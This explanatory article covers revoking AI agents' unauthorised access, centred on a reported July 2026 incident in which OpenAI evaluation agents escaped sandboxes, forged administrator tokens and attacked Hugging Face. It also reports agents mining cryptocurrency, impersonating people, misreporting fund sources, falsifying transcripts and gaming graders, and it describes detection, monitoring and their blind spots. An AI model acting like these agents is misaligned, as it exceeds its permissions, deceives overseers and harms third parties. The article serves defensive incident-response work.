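# Revoking an AI agent's unauthorised access to compute, accounts and resources

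## What an agent can hold without permission, and who can take it away

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so it can act on computer systems over many steps. Its access is unauthorised when it uses a computer, an account or money without permission from someone entitled to give it. Companies have long had to lock intruders and former employees out of their systems. Doing the same to AI agents became pressing in 2026, when several developers disclosed that agents under test had got into systems outside the test. In July, agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

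*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, divides an agent's loop into planning, acting with the tools it has, and observing the outcome. The model does the planning. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. The model and harness can sit on different machines, which matters a good deal when somebody wants to stop the agent.

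### The vocabulary of access

Suppose an online shop has an agent look after its website. The shop is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. To change the site, the agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, key, token or certificate. Many of the credentials that programs use are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, with no identity check. A service issues its tokens with a secret called a signing key, and anyone who holds that key can make new valid tokens.

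Logging in opens a session, a period of access that may continue after the credential is cancelled. For example, a phone may keep receiving email after its owner changes the password on a laptop.

A workload is a program or group of programs running on a cluster (a set of linked computers) or a cloud account. The shop's website is one workload, and the nightly job that prepares its invoices is another. Egress is network traffic that leaves a controlled environment, whether it is a harmless request for a software update or the customer list being sent to a stranger. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever has the file and enough hardware can run the model, even after its provider stops offering it. The shop probably has no weights, because it pays for a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers and which the agent reaches over the network.

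### Five kinds of unauthorised access

Unauthorised access comes in five kinds, and a new password fully cures none of them.

In the least dramatic kind of unauthorised access, an agent uses a valid credential from its operator to do something nobody approved. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote, but never ran, scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. If it had set up a standing forwarding rule, the copies would have continued after a password change, because such a rule does not need to log in again. The operator has to narrow or withdraw the permission itself and then undo whatever the agent set up while it had it. Sometimes the excess permission is an accident. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at the security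 firm Forescout, describes evaluations in which testers told models that they were in a simulation while configuration errors left a route to the real internet open. Revoking that access means closing the route, since it does not depend on a password.

The next kind is a found or stolen credential. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an OpenAI research model that needed test currency for a programming task. It searched for wallets whose recovery phrases were public, found 362 addresses, and spent funds from one of them. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which anyone can regenerate a wallet's keys. The test currency had no value, but the case is instructive because nobody can change a recovery phrase, so an owner can only move the funds to a new wallet. The model also left the source of the funds out of its final report, and OpenAI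 discovered this on 25 September, three months later.

An ordinary password is easier to replace than a signing key, though open sessions and existing tokens may keep working. A stolen signing key is much worse because the agent could keep making valid tokens, however many times passwords were changed, until the service replaced the key and refused every token made with the old one. According to Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*, it is unclear whether models absorb some of these logins during training or are good at finding them online. If models absorb them during training, deleting the web page that exposed a password will not help, and the owner has to cancel the password.

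A credential can also have more than one unauthorised user. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates models, one agent used another's access to the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Mint, the agent with the original access left a text file proposing rules for sharing, which worked until one of the two locked the other out. While they were sharing, stopping only one agent would have left the other with access.

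An agent may also hold a credential or account that it created. Fortune (2026) reported that, during the institute's tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model made fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Some of the fake profiles impersonated real people to try to persuade a human to approve the agent's actions. Changing the password of the agent's original account does not disable the accounts and keys that the agent created. Somebody has to find and disable each one, perhaps without the logs that would have listed them, and reverse any approval that a false identity obtained.

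An agent that diverts or takes over computing power may need no credential, because it is already running on the machine. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) describes one case second-hand, so the details call for some caution. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba noticed a burst of security alerts from its training servers, with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first assumed it was a conventional intrusion, then found that its own agent had opened a concealed connection to an outside computer, although no prompt had asked for mining or the connection. Changing a password does not stop a running program, because the program does not log in again. The owner has to stop the program, remove any scheduled job that would restart it, and close the outside connection.

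Takeover is harder to undo than diversion. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes the July agents as ending up in control of the cluster running their own evaluation. When an agent controls the software that manages a cluster, the owner's stop commands may pass through programs the agent can alter.

The last kind is a copy of the agent running elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers have demonstrated one form of replication in a deliberately simplified test, according to *The AI That Refuses to Die*, a retelling of the study in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter. Changing passwords could disable the credentials a copy took with it, but the copy and anything it had since acquired would keep running. Removing the copy means stopping it on the new machine, which may belong to someone who has never heard of the operator.

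Real incidents combine these kinds of access. An agent with too broad a permission may find a password, use it to open an account, and start programs from that account. Cancelling the password would then leave the permission, the account and the programs in place.

### Revocation, containment, eviction and reclaiming

Revocation means making a credential, session or permission stop working. It acts on one of these at a time, so it can succeed while the agent carries on by another route. Eviction means removing every way an intruder can act on a system, including hidden accounts and altered software. It fails if even one foothold remains, meaning something left on the system that lets the intruder return.

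Containment limits what the agent can reach while it is still there. If the online shop cuts its server off from the internet, it contains the agent on that server without removing anything. Reclaiming is the last step, when the owner gets its machines, accounts and money back and has good reason to trust the condition they are in. The shop might rebuild the server from a clean copy of the software before putting the website back online.

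A company that says it has "revoked the agent's access" may have done all of this or only cancelled a token, so anyone judging the work should ask which it did.

### Who can act, and with what

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents' owners share. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can act on the whole system by itself. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can do so, and on the open internet there is no central authority. They wrote about agents that interact in the course of business, but the same pattern applies to intrusions. An agent starts on systems its operator controls, and each boundary it crosses adds another party whose help the operator needs.

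| Who | What they control | What they can do | Where their reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The harness, its own machines, the credentials it issued | Stop the agent, cancel those credentials, cut egress, rebuild the machines | Accounts and machines that belong to others |
| Model provider | The servers on which a hosted model runs | Refuse the agent's requests, close the customer's account | Programs the agent has already started; models running from weights elsewhere |
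| Cloud host | Rented machines and the accounts that rent them | Suspend the account, stop workloads, cut connections, preserve disks as evidence | Machines outside its own service |
| Account provider (email, code hosting, social network) | The accounts, sessions and signing keys of its service | Close accounts, end sessions, replace signing keys | Other services; it must also tell the agent's accounts from real people's |
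| Payment provider | Cards, balances and transfers | Freeze funds and refuse payments, so that rented machines lapse | Cryptocurrency in a wallet whose keys the agent holds |
| Court or state | Legal power over people, companies and property in its territory | Order a company to act, authorise a search or seizure | Foreign territory, unless another state helps; cases with nobody to receive the order |

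One organisation can fill several rows. In July, OpenAI was both operator and model provider. A victim has the powers of an account provider or host only over its own systems, so Hugging Face could lock the July agents out but could not stop them. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that the agents turned back to OpenAI's infrastructure and continued there until OpenAI began shutting down the runs.

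ITWeb also points out that nobody can switch off a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the protocol, the shared rules by which the currency works. An exchange can still refuse to convert the contents into ordinary money, so the payment row partly applies here, but only when the agent needs someone to accept the funds.

### Hosted models and models that run from their own weights

An agent on a hosted model has to contact the provider for every step of planning. The harness sends a description of the situation over the network, and the provider's servers run the model and return an answer. If the provider refuses the request, the harness has nothing to act on. The provider can therefore halt an agent on a machine it doesn't control, in a country where it has no staff, provided it can identify the requests. Refusing requests doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A mining program that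 the agent started an hour earlier doesn't need the model and will keep running, and the agent's accounts and stolen tokens stay valid for anyone who obtains them.

An agent that has the model's weights on its own machine doesn't send requests to the company that trained the model, so the company has no requests to refuse. The model runs on the same machine as the harness or on another machine the harness can reach. Only someone who controls the hardware, its electricity or its network connection can stop the agent. The practical obstacle for the agent is getting enough hardware, since the strongest models need far more than an ordinary computer has.

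An agent that changes its supplier falls between these two cases. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that the testing lab Irregular observed agents replacing their underlying model without a human telling them to. It is therefore safer to assume that an agent depends on hosted models in general than that it depends on any one provider. An agent with a second provider's credential, or the money to buy one, might keep running after the first provider refuses to serve it. Cutting it off completely would then require several companies to act on the same information.

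### How far agents have got

Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four things that people often conflate as "rogue AI": breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Writing on 9 October 2026, he judged that only breaking in and breaking out had happened, and that the other two remained hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system by technical means or trickery, as cybercriminals routinely do. Breaking out, in the plain sense, means leaving an environment built to contain the agent. The July agents did both. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) also mentions breakouts at Meta and at Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, and quotes security specialists who were not surprised. A full escape would presumably put the agent where neither its operator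 nor its model provider could stop it. For an agent with its own weights, that means a copy running on hardware beyond their control. Insider infiltration suggests an agent that uses a trusted position in an organisation to work against it.

Sourbut's judgement still seems to hold after the events since October. The most serious began on 20 October, when about 40 agents run by the research firm Trajectory Labs started probing the live website of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, for administrator credentials and confidential test logs. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog relaying the news site BleepingComputer, says that the firm had given them an impossible task and ordered them never to give up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy, some of the agents found the real server and reconnected to it. The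 agents were persistent, but Trajectory Labs still ran them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that a series of outages in November at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase led to speculation that an AI was responsible, but investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

Two well-known researchers have described the July intrusion in ways that sound closer to a full escape. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. Christiano argues that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents had no ambition to take over fully and did not treat humans as obstacles. Neither claim contradicts Sourbut, because they concern how much the agents controlled for a time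 and what they were after. Revocation depends on whether anybody could still turn the agents off, and OpenAI could once it had noticed the intrusion.

ITWeb argues that to do without an operator, an agent would have to earn revenue, hold the funds in a wallet whose keys it possesses, buy its own computing power, and replicate. The July agents did none of these, and somebody else was paying for every machine they used. ITWeb also argues that all four capabilities can be bought today, so only procuring them remains. That is plausible for the wallet and the rented machines, but less convincing for replication, because a test on machines configured to let the agent in is weak evidence about machines whose owners are trying to keep it out.

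The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence against insider infiltration than against full escape. A full escape would probably leave traces in someone's bills or network logs, while an agent that quietly misused a trusted position would be using credentials that its operator had good reason to leave in place.

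## How OpenAI and Hugging Face removed the same agents in July 2026

The July 2026 intrusion is the best documented case of people trying to take access away from AI agents. Both companies published timelines, and OpenAI let outside researchers read many of the agents' records. OpenAI tried twice to cut off the agents. Its first attempt, on 5 July, failed within about a day after testing restarted. Hugging Face then removed the agents from its own systems without knowing whose they were. OpenAI began its second attempt on 19 July and was still finding things to shut down ten days later.

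OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find and exploit a security flaw in a piece of software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its commercial models run with because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted on its own package server. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent, carried out most of the actions that followed. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

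### One credential for many agents

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the package server, according to its technical report on the incident. The credential was meant for downloading packages, but agents could also use it to leave files on the server. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and replied, and the notes grew into a message board. Up to that point the agents had used only the access OpenAI had given them.

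Shared credentials make it harder to revoke a single agent's access. A log that records only the credential doesn't show which agent used it, and cancelling the credential cuts off every workload that relies on it, including authorised ones.

By 26 May agents had found a flaw that let them use the package server to fetch pages from the internet. Around the same time, a month before the first security alert, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 26 May other agents, in an unrelated workload, found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create material on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

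On 26 June agents used a second flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's token, and within 25 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections to see which services answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

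That advice looks bad in hindsight, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The agents had also been installing plugins, added software that let them run commands on the server. The first confirmed use of one was on 29 June, so stopping the run on the 27th would have come before it. Stopping the run might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, though, because the agents later got out through a different flaw, in new runs.

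### The revocation of 5 July

The agents' traffic grew until it crashed the package server late on 4 July. Responders working to restore the service found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories (storage areas on the server), the plugins and altered settings. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage as evidence, and revoked the agents' credentials.

A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths, restricted the kinds of request agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also cleared the message board and believed it had fixed the problem. It had some reason to think so, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed on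 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet.

This work had gone well beyond a password change, covering the shared credential, the administrator accounts, the plugins and the known flaw. But it dealt with one compromised server as if that were the whole problem, and several things survived it.

The first was the sandboxes' route to the internet, which still ran through Artifactory on the rebuilt server. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Fixing one flaw in the server is weak protection when that many capable agents are looking for the next one.

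Revoking credentials would also not have ended some of the remaining access. The agents rebuilt their message board by writing messages in folder names. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs from an OpenAI conference talk that they did this through an interface that required no login. On 9 July the server also issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that had not identified themselves. The agents tried to turn these tokens into administrator rights but failed.

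OpenAI notes that the research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. In retrospective reviews, OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication and the probing of infrastructure. Wiping the notes from the server did not undo this training. A human intruder who loses every foothold has to break in again from outside, but here the operator was starting new agents inside, with the same learned behaviour as the old ones.

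Restarting the test unchanged also gave a new set of persistent agents the same problems that had pushed earlier ones towards cheating. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for detection and response. The responders of 27 June had recognised the message board, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July these leaders were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. They apparently approved the fixes as a repair to a server, without knowing that agents were sharing methods and credentials across runs.

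### Inside Hugging Face

The agents first took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and attacked Hugging Face from there rather than directly from OpenAI's network. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers return their own secrets when they processed it. That afternoon agents began running commands on the servers.

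Roughly 700 agents took part. OpenAI says agents ran code on 41 production workers (the programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached production.

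Hugging Face detected the intrusion with language models that sort through security records to separate real signals from noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Several signals, taken together, exposed the intrusion. The company closed the two flaws in its dataset processing, removed the footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

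All of those steps were necessary because the agents held working keys and had put a small program on the workers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. They had also used a stolen key to enrol the Modal application in Hugging Face's private network. On many such networks, a machine stays enrolled after the owner cancels the key that admitted it, so someone has to remove the machine too.

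Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. This change suggests that weekend alerts had been slower, since the agents did most of their damage on a Saturday and Sunday.

The fuller account came on 27 July in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes its summary at length. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It retrieved agent logs from the outside base during what it calls its counter-intervention, and matched them to its own records. (Schneier also asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI, which is a question for the law on computer misuse.)

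The widely repeated 17,600 figure is better evidence of how much defenders had to read than of how much the agents achieved. It includes commands run on the outside base before any agent reached Hugging Face's production systems, and it leaves out whatever Hugging Face couldn't recover. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed on the company's own systems. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model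 they can run themselves, but it doesn't conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. It later emerged that the agents under investigation had been running with such filters switched off.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, and the recovered actions end that day. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an agent that rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path, so evicting it was evidently hard.

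But the attack was already fading. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* fall from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, but they don't know why. Hugging Face's measures seem to have held, but they were never tested against the full group of agents.

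### The signing key left in the cache

Meanwhile the agents had broken into OpenAI's package server again. On the morning of 13 July they used another unknown flaw to run code on it and steal its signing key, then used the key to make themselves an administrator token. OpenAI did not notice. The encrypted key, the means to decrypt it and the code for making tokens remained in a part of the server's cache (its store of recently fetched files) that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

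Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation found this material. They ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. They decrypted the key and issued themselves new administrator tokens, which the server accepted. OpenAI points out that, with the key, these agents did not need to keep a hidden program on the server. Their access depended on a few stored files, so a search for suspicious accounts or running programs would have missed it.

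The earlier agents shared tools with other agents working at the same time, and some of the files outlasted the agents that left them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* calls these leftovers escape plans for future models, but OpenAI's account doesn't support that purpose. The effect for a defender is the same either way, because later agents can use what earlier ones leave, even if they run on another model. Different agents were at work in this episode, so ITWeb's description of agents turning back from Hugging Face to OpenAI's own systems doesn't fit it.

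OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity requests at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43 agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud secrets store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine underneath the package server, and at 16:48 an agent created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

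The damage in those five and a half hours was considerable. Once an intruder has read a secret, its owner has to treat it as exposed even if no one has used it, so OpenAI had hundreds of credentials to assess from the 14:43 entry alone.

### How two investigations became one

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face described an autonomous agent system but said it did not know which model the system used. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not at first connect the alert of 19 July to the incident, because nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face.

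While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found the link to Hugging Face. Agents had been storing stolen material in a user's account at a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They had got in with a password or token that was already public. The preserved files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them.

Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own incident. The credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected were therefore the ones that Hugging Face's intruder had taken. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account in its evidence. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July. OpenAI's written account confirms only the two replacements, although Willison writes as though Hugging Face had revoked everything by then.

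OpenAI learned of the agents' break-in at Hugging Face by luck, a week after it had ended, because other agents set off an alarm while attacking OpenAI. Without the courtesy of reporting leaked credentials to their owner, the two companies might have kept investigating separately for some time. Comparing the credentials quickly connected the two investigations, because finding the same stolen secrets in both sets of evidence is hard to explain as coincidence, while heavy automated traffic from a cloud service is not.

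### The clean-up from 20 July

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders terminated six pods (the units in which a cluster runs programs) that the models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that had carried the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The account made at 16:48 the previous day lasted until 00:55, a little over eight hours.

This time OpenAI targeted what the first attempt had left in place. It blocked all ExploitGym runs. At first it denied research sandboxes all outbound network access. It also cut them off from the package server, then removed the server from that environment. It wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised, and started a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. This response takes far more work than blocking a vulnerable path, but it doesn't depend on having found every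 flaw or leftover file.

By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model's family, and staff had reported that all workloads using the family were shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it, which suggests that the reported shutdown was incomplete. On 29 July it found and shut down another of the family's checkpoints (saved versions of a model), which was still running with little traffic. OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, deleted available copies from their old locations and began changing their encryption keys.

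The last checkpoint shows that OpenAI's list of running models was still incomplete six days after the reported shutdown, even though OpenAI owned the machines, had the weights and had the whole company working on the problem. OpenAI has since begun building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task.

### How long each step took

The intervals below come from timestamps that OpenAI and Hugging Face published, with times in UTC. OpenAI gives only the date of the June alert, so the two intervals that start from it are in whole days.

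| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator access to the package server, 26 June 20:15 | OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July 19:50 | Almost 9 days |
| First security alert, 27 June | First revocation, 5 July | 8 days |
| Rebuilt server online, 6 July 01:16 | Agents on the internet again, 8 July 00:06 | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| Agents on the internet again, 8 July 00:06 | Hugging Face's servers first return secrets, 11 July 04:38 | 3 days 4½ hours |
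| First secrets returned, 11 July 04:38 | Last recovered action, 13 July 14:14 | 2 days 9½ hours |
| Agents on the internet again, 8 July 00:06 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July 17:37 | 11 days 17½ hours |
| Second alert, 19 July 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First security alert, 27 June | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 32 days |

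OpenAI received its first alert two weeks before the agents got anything out of Hugging Face's production systems. Better sensors would have helped after 8 July, when the agents were outside for more than eleven days before anybody began to stop them. In June, though, the sensor worked, and responders understood much of what they saw but decided to let the run continue. OpenAI has since set a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

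The comparison with Hugging Face is a little unfair to OpenAI. Hugging Face saw hostile activity on production systems and had no reason to let it continue. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, so it had to work out which hacking was part of the test.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

Much of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

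They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. They established that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. The reasoning showed that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the automated scorer worked, because many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible and hoped to fool it. Hugging Face had instead inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions.

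The findings have limits. The material was too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

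The transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents had found a way to make a record show one command while a different one ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications of this kind. OpenAI, however, says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records. Still, anyone listing accounts to delete would be wise to work from the server that holds the accounts, not from the agents' transcripts.

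The researchers' review covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. It did not cover OpenAI's investigation, its planned repairs, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the earlier incidents during training. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or set out to confirm it. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its key findings, but as a consultant retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. The 22 accounts, the 311 repositories and the final checkpoint are therefore OpenAI's own findings.

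## Noticing the access and deciding to stop it

Noticing unauthorised access and deciding to act on it are separate tasks, and OpenAI failed at both in the summer of 2026. In June an alarm went off, but staff let the run continue. On 13 July agents stole the package server's signing key and nobody noticed.

### What each signal catches and misses

An agent that sends data out or takes instructions from outside has to use the network. A firewall can record each destination and flag any that a workload has not contacted before. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, also recommends flagging programs that encode or split data just before sending it, based on its stage-by-stage analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion. These checks are much better at catching an agent that connects to an unfamiliar address than one that uses a familiar address. The July agents left OpenAI's network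 through a package server they had permission to use, and controlled Hugging Face's machines by exchanging files through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site.

Blocking web traffic doesn't stop all outbound traffic either. A computer looks up a website's numerical address before connecting to it, and some sandboxes allow these lookups while blocking all other traffic. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how the security firm Check Point used lookups to carry data out of ChatGPT's code sandbox and commands back in. OpenAI fixed that flaw on 20 February 2026. Seven months later, an OpenAI agent in training used lookups to reach an outside chatbot.

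Identity requests are another good source of alarms. A cloud service can log each time a program requests a new token or checks what its account may do. Most programs make the same requests repeatedly, so a change stands out. For example, the job that prepares an online shop's invoices requests the same few things every night, so a sudden request for a list of every stored password would be odd. Elastic suggests alerts for a key used from a new address and for a token in use from several addresses at once. Unusual identity requests finally exposed OpenAI's agents on 19 July. But an agent will not stand out if it uses a valid credential from the usual machine for roughly the usual purpose, as the agents that started the message board in May did.

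The owner can easily check for new accounts and keys by comparing those that exist with those that somebody approved. In June, agents created accounts on OpenAI's package server that took nine days to discover. An automatic alert for every new administrator would probably have exposed them sooner. The alert would not have helped once agents had the signing key, because they then no longer needed an account. The owner's check also doesn't cover accounts that an agent opens at another company.

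Processor use and bills can expose an agent that takes computing power. They work best on lightly used machines, or on a cloud account whose owner rents the same few machines every month. They work badly in AI training, where the owner wants every processor busy all the time. A bill also arrives late and shows how much computing power somebody used but not what for. An agent that copies passwords uses too little computing power to show up in either.

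A decoy credential is a fake password or key that the owner leaves where an intruder would look. Decoys produce few false alarms because no legitimate program has a reason to try them, so any attempt deserves attention. They seem well suited to catching agents like the ones in July, which collected credentials and tested whether they worked. OpenAI lists "deception-based tripwires" among the detection methods it is adding, but it has published no results. Decoys will miss an agent that doesn't find them or that recognises them as fake.

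The operator can also have a second model read an agent's reasoning and the commands it runs. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent has connected to anything, whereas an outside intruder's thoughts are normally hidden. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that reasoned, during the attack, that it was "potentially outside intended scope" and then considered its goal anyway. OpenAI also found that the agents' reasoning was very explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated graders.

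An operator should monitor an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning, because the reasoning can misrepresent the agent's motives. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it from Anthropic, in which this happened. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. OpenAI also has a tool that reviews an agent's riskier commands before they run. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it was tried on. Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning during the attack and had to rely on their actions alone.

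A victim may still be able to tell that the intruder is an agent. Elastic lists several signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed, such as repeating a step that had already worked, following a skilled move with a garbled command, and searching for the names of test tasks. Elastic advises using these signs as context, not as grounds for blocking anything. Recognising an agent is useful because it may have an operator who can switch it off.

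### The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency

The mining case at Alibaba shows how these signals work together. *Let It Flow*, the team's paper, describes it more fully than the retellings do. The agent ran on a model called ROME, which the team was training by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for completing tasks.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised security alerts early one morning, some of them about attempts to reach the internal network. The team suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

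The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system records and the records of each training episode. The strange traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the actions that produced the traffic. The agent had opened an outside connection that could have let somebody reach the machine despite the firewall, and it had mined on processors assigned to its own training.

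The agent was misusing processors, but the network revealed it. According to the paper, the first signal did not come from the training curves, the graphs that researchers watch to see how well a model is learning. A team that relied on those graphs might have kept paying for the mining for some time.

The paper's account gives no dates, so it is unknown how long the agent had been mining before the first alert or how long the researchers took to trace it. The behaviour recurred in later runs after the first alert, while the researchers were looking for another cause.

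The agent's motive is also less clear than some retellings suggest. The researchers describe its behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Bloch goes further in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, a briefing from the law firm Allens, and says the agent had worked out that more computing power would help it do its job. The paper doesn't support this, and the mining took processors away from the training. The researchers' description is vaguer than Bloch's but closer to what their logs can show.

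### Finding the agent behind a shared credential

Alibaba's researchers had to work out which of many episodes an alert came from. Investigators face a similar problem when hundreds of agents share a credential.

Besides the credential, the server usually records a time and a network address. The address may identify the sandbox that sent the request, and the operator's scheduling records should show which run was using that sandbox at the time. The investigator can then check whether the agent's actions in that run's transcript fit the request. If every step matches, that is good evidence that the agent sent the request, provided the server's and operator's clocks agree and the operator keeps the records after deleting the sandbox.

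This chain breaks if many sandboxes share one address, or if the agent sends its traffic through another machine, because the server then records that machine's address. Transcripts need checking against network records made outside the sandbox, because some of the July agents had learned to falsify what their transcripts showed.

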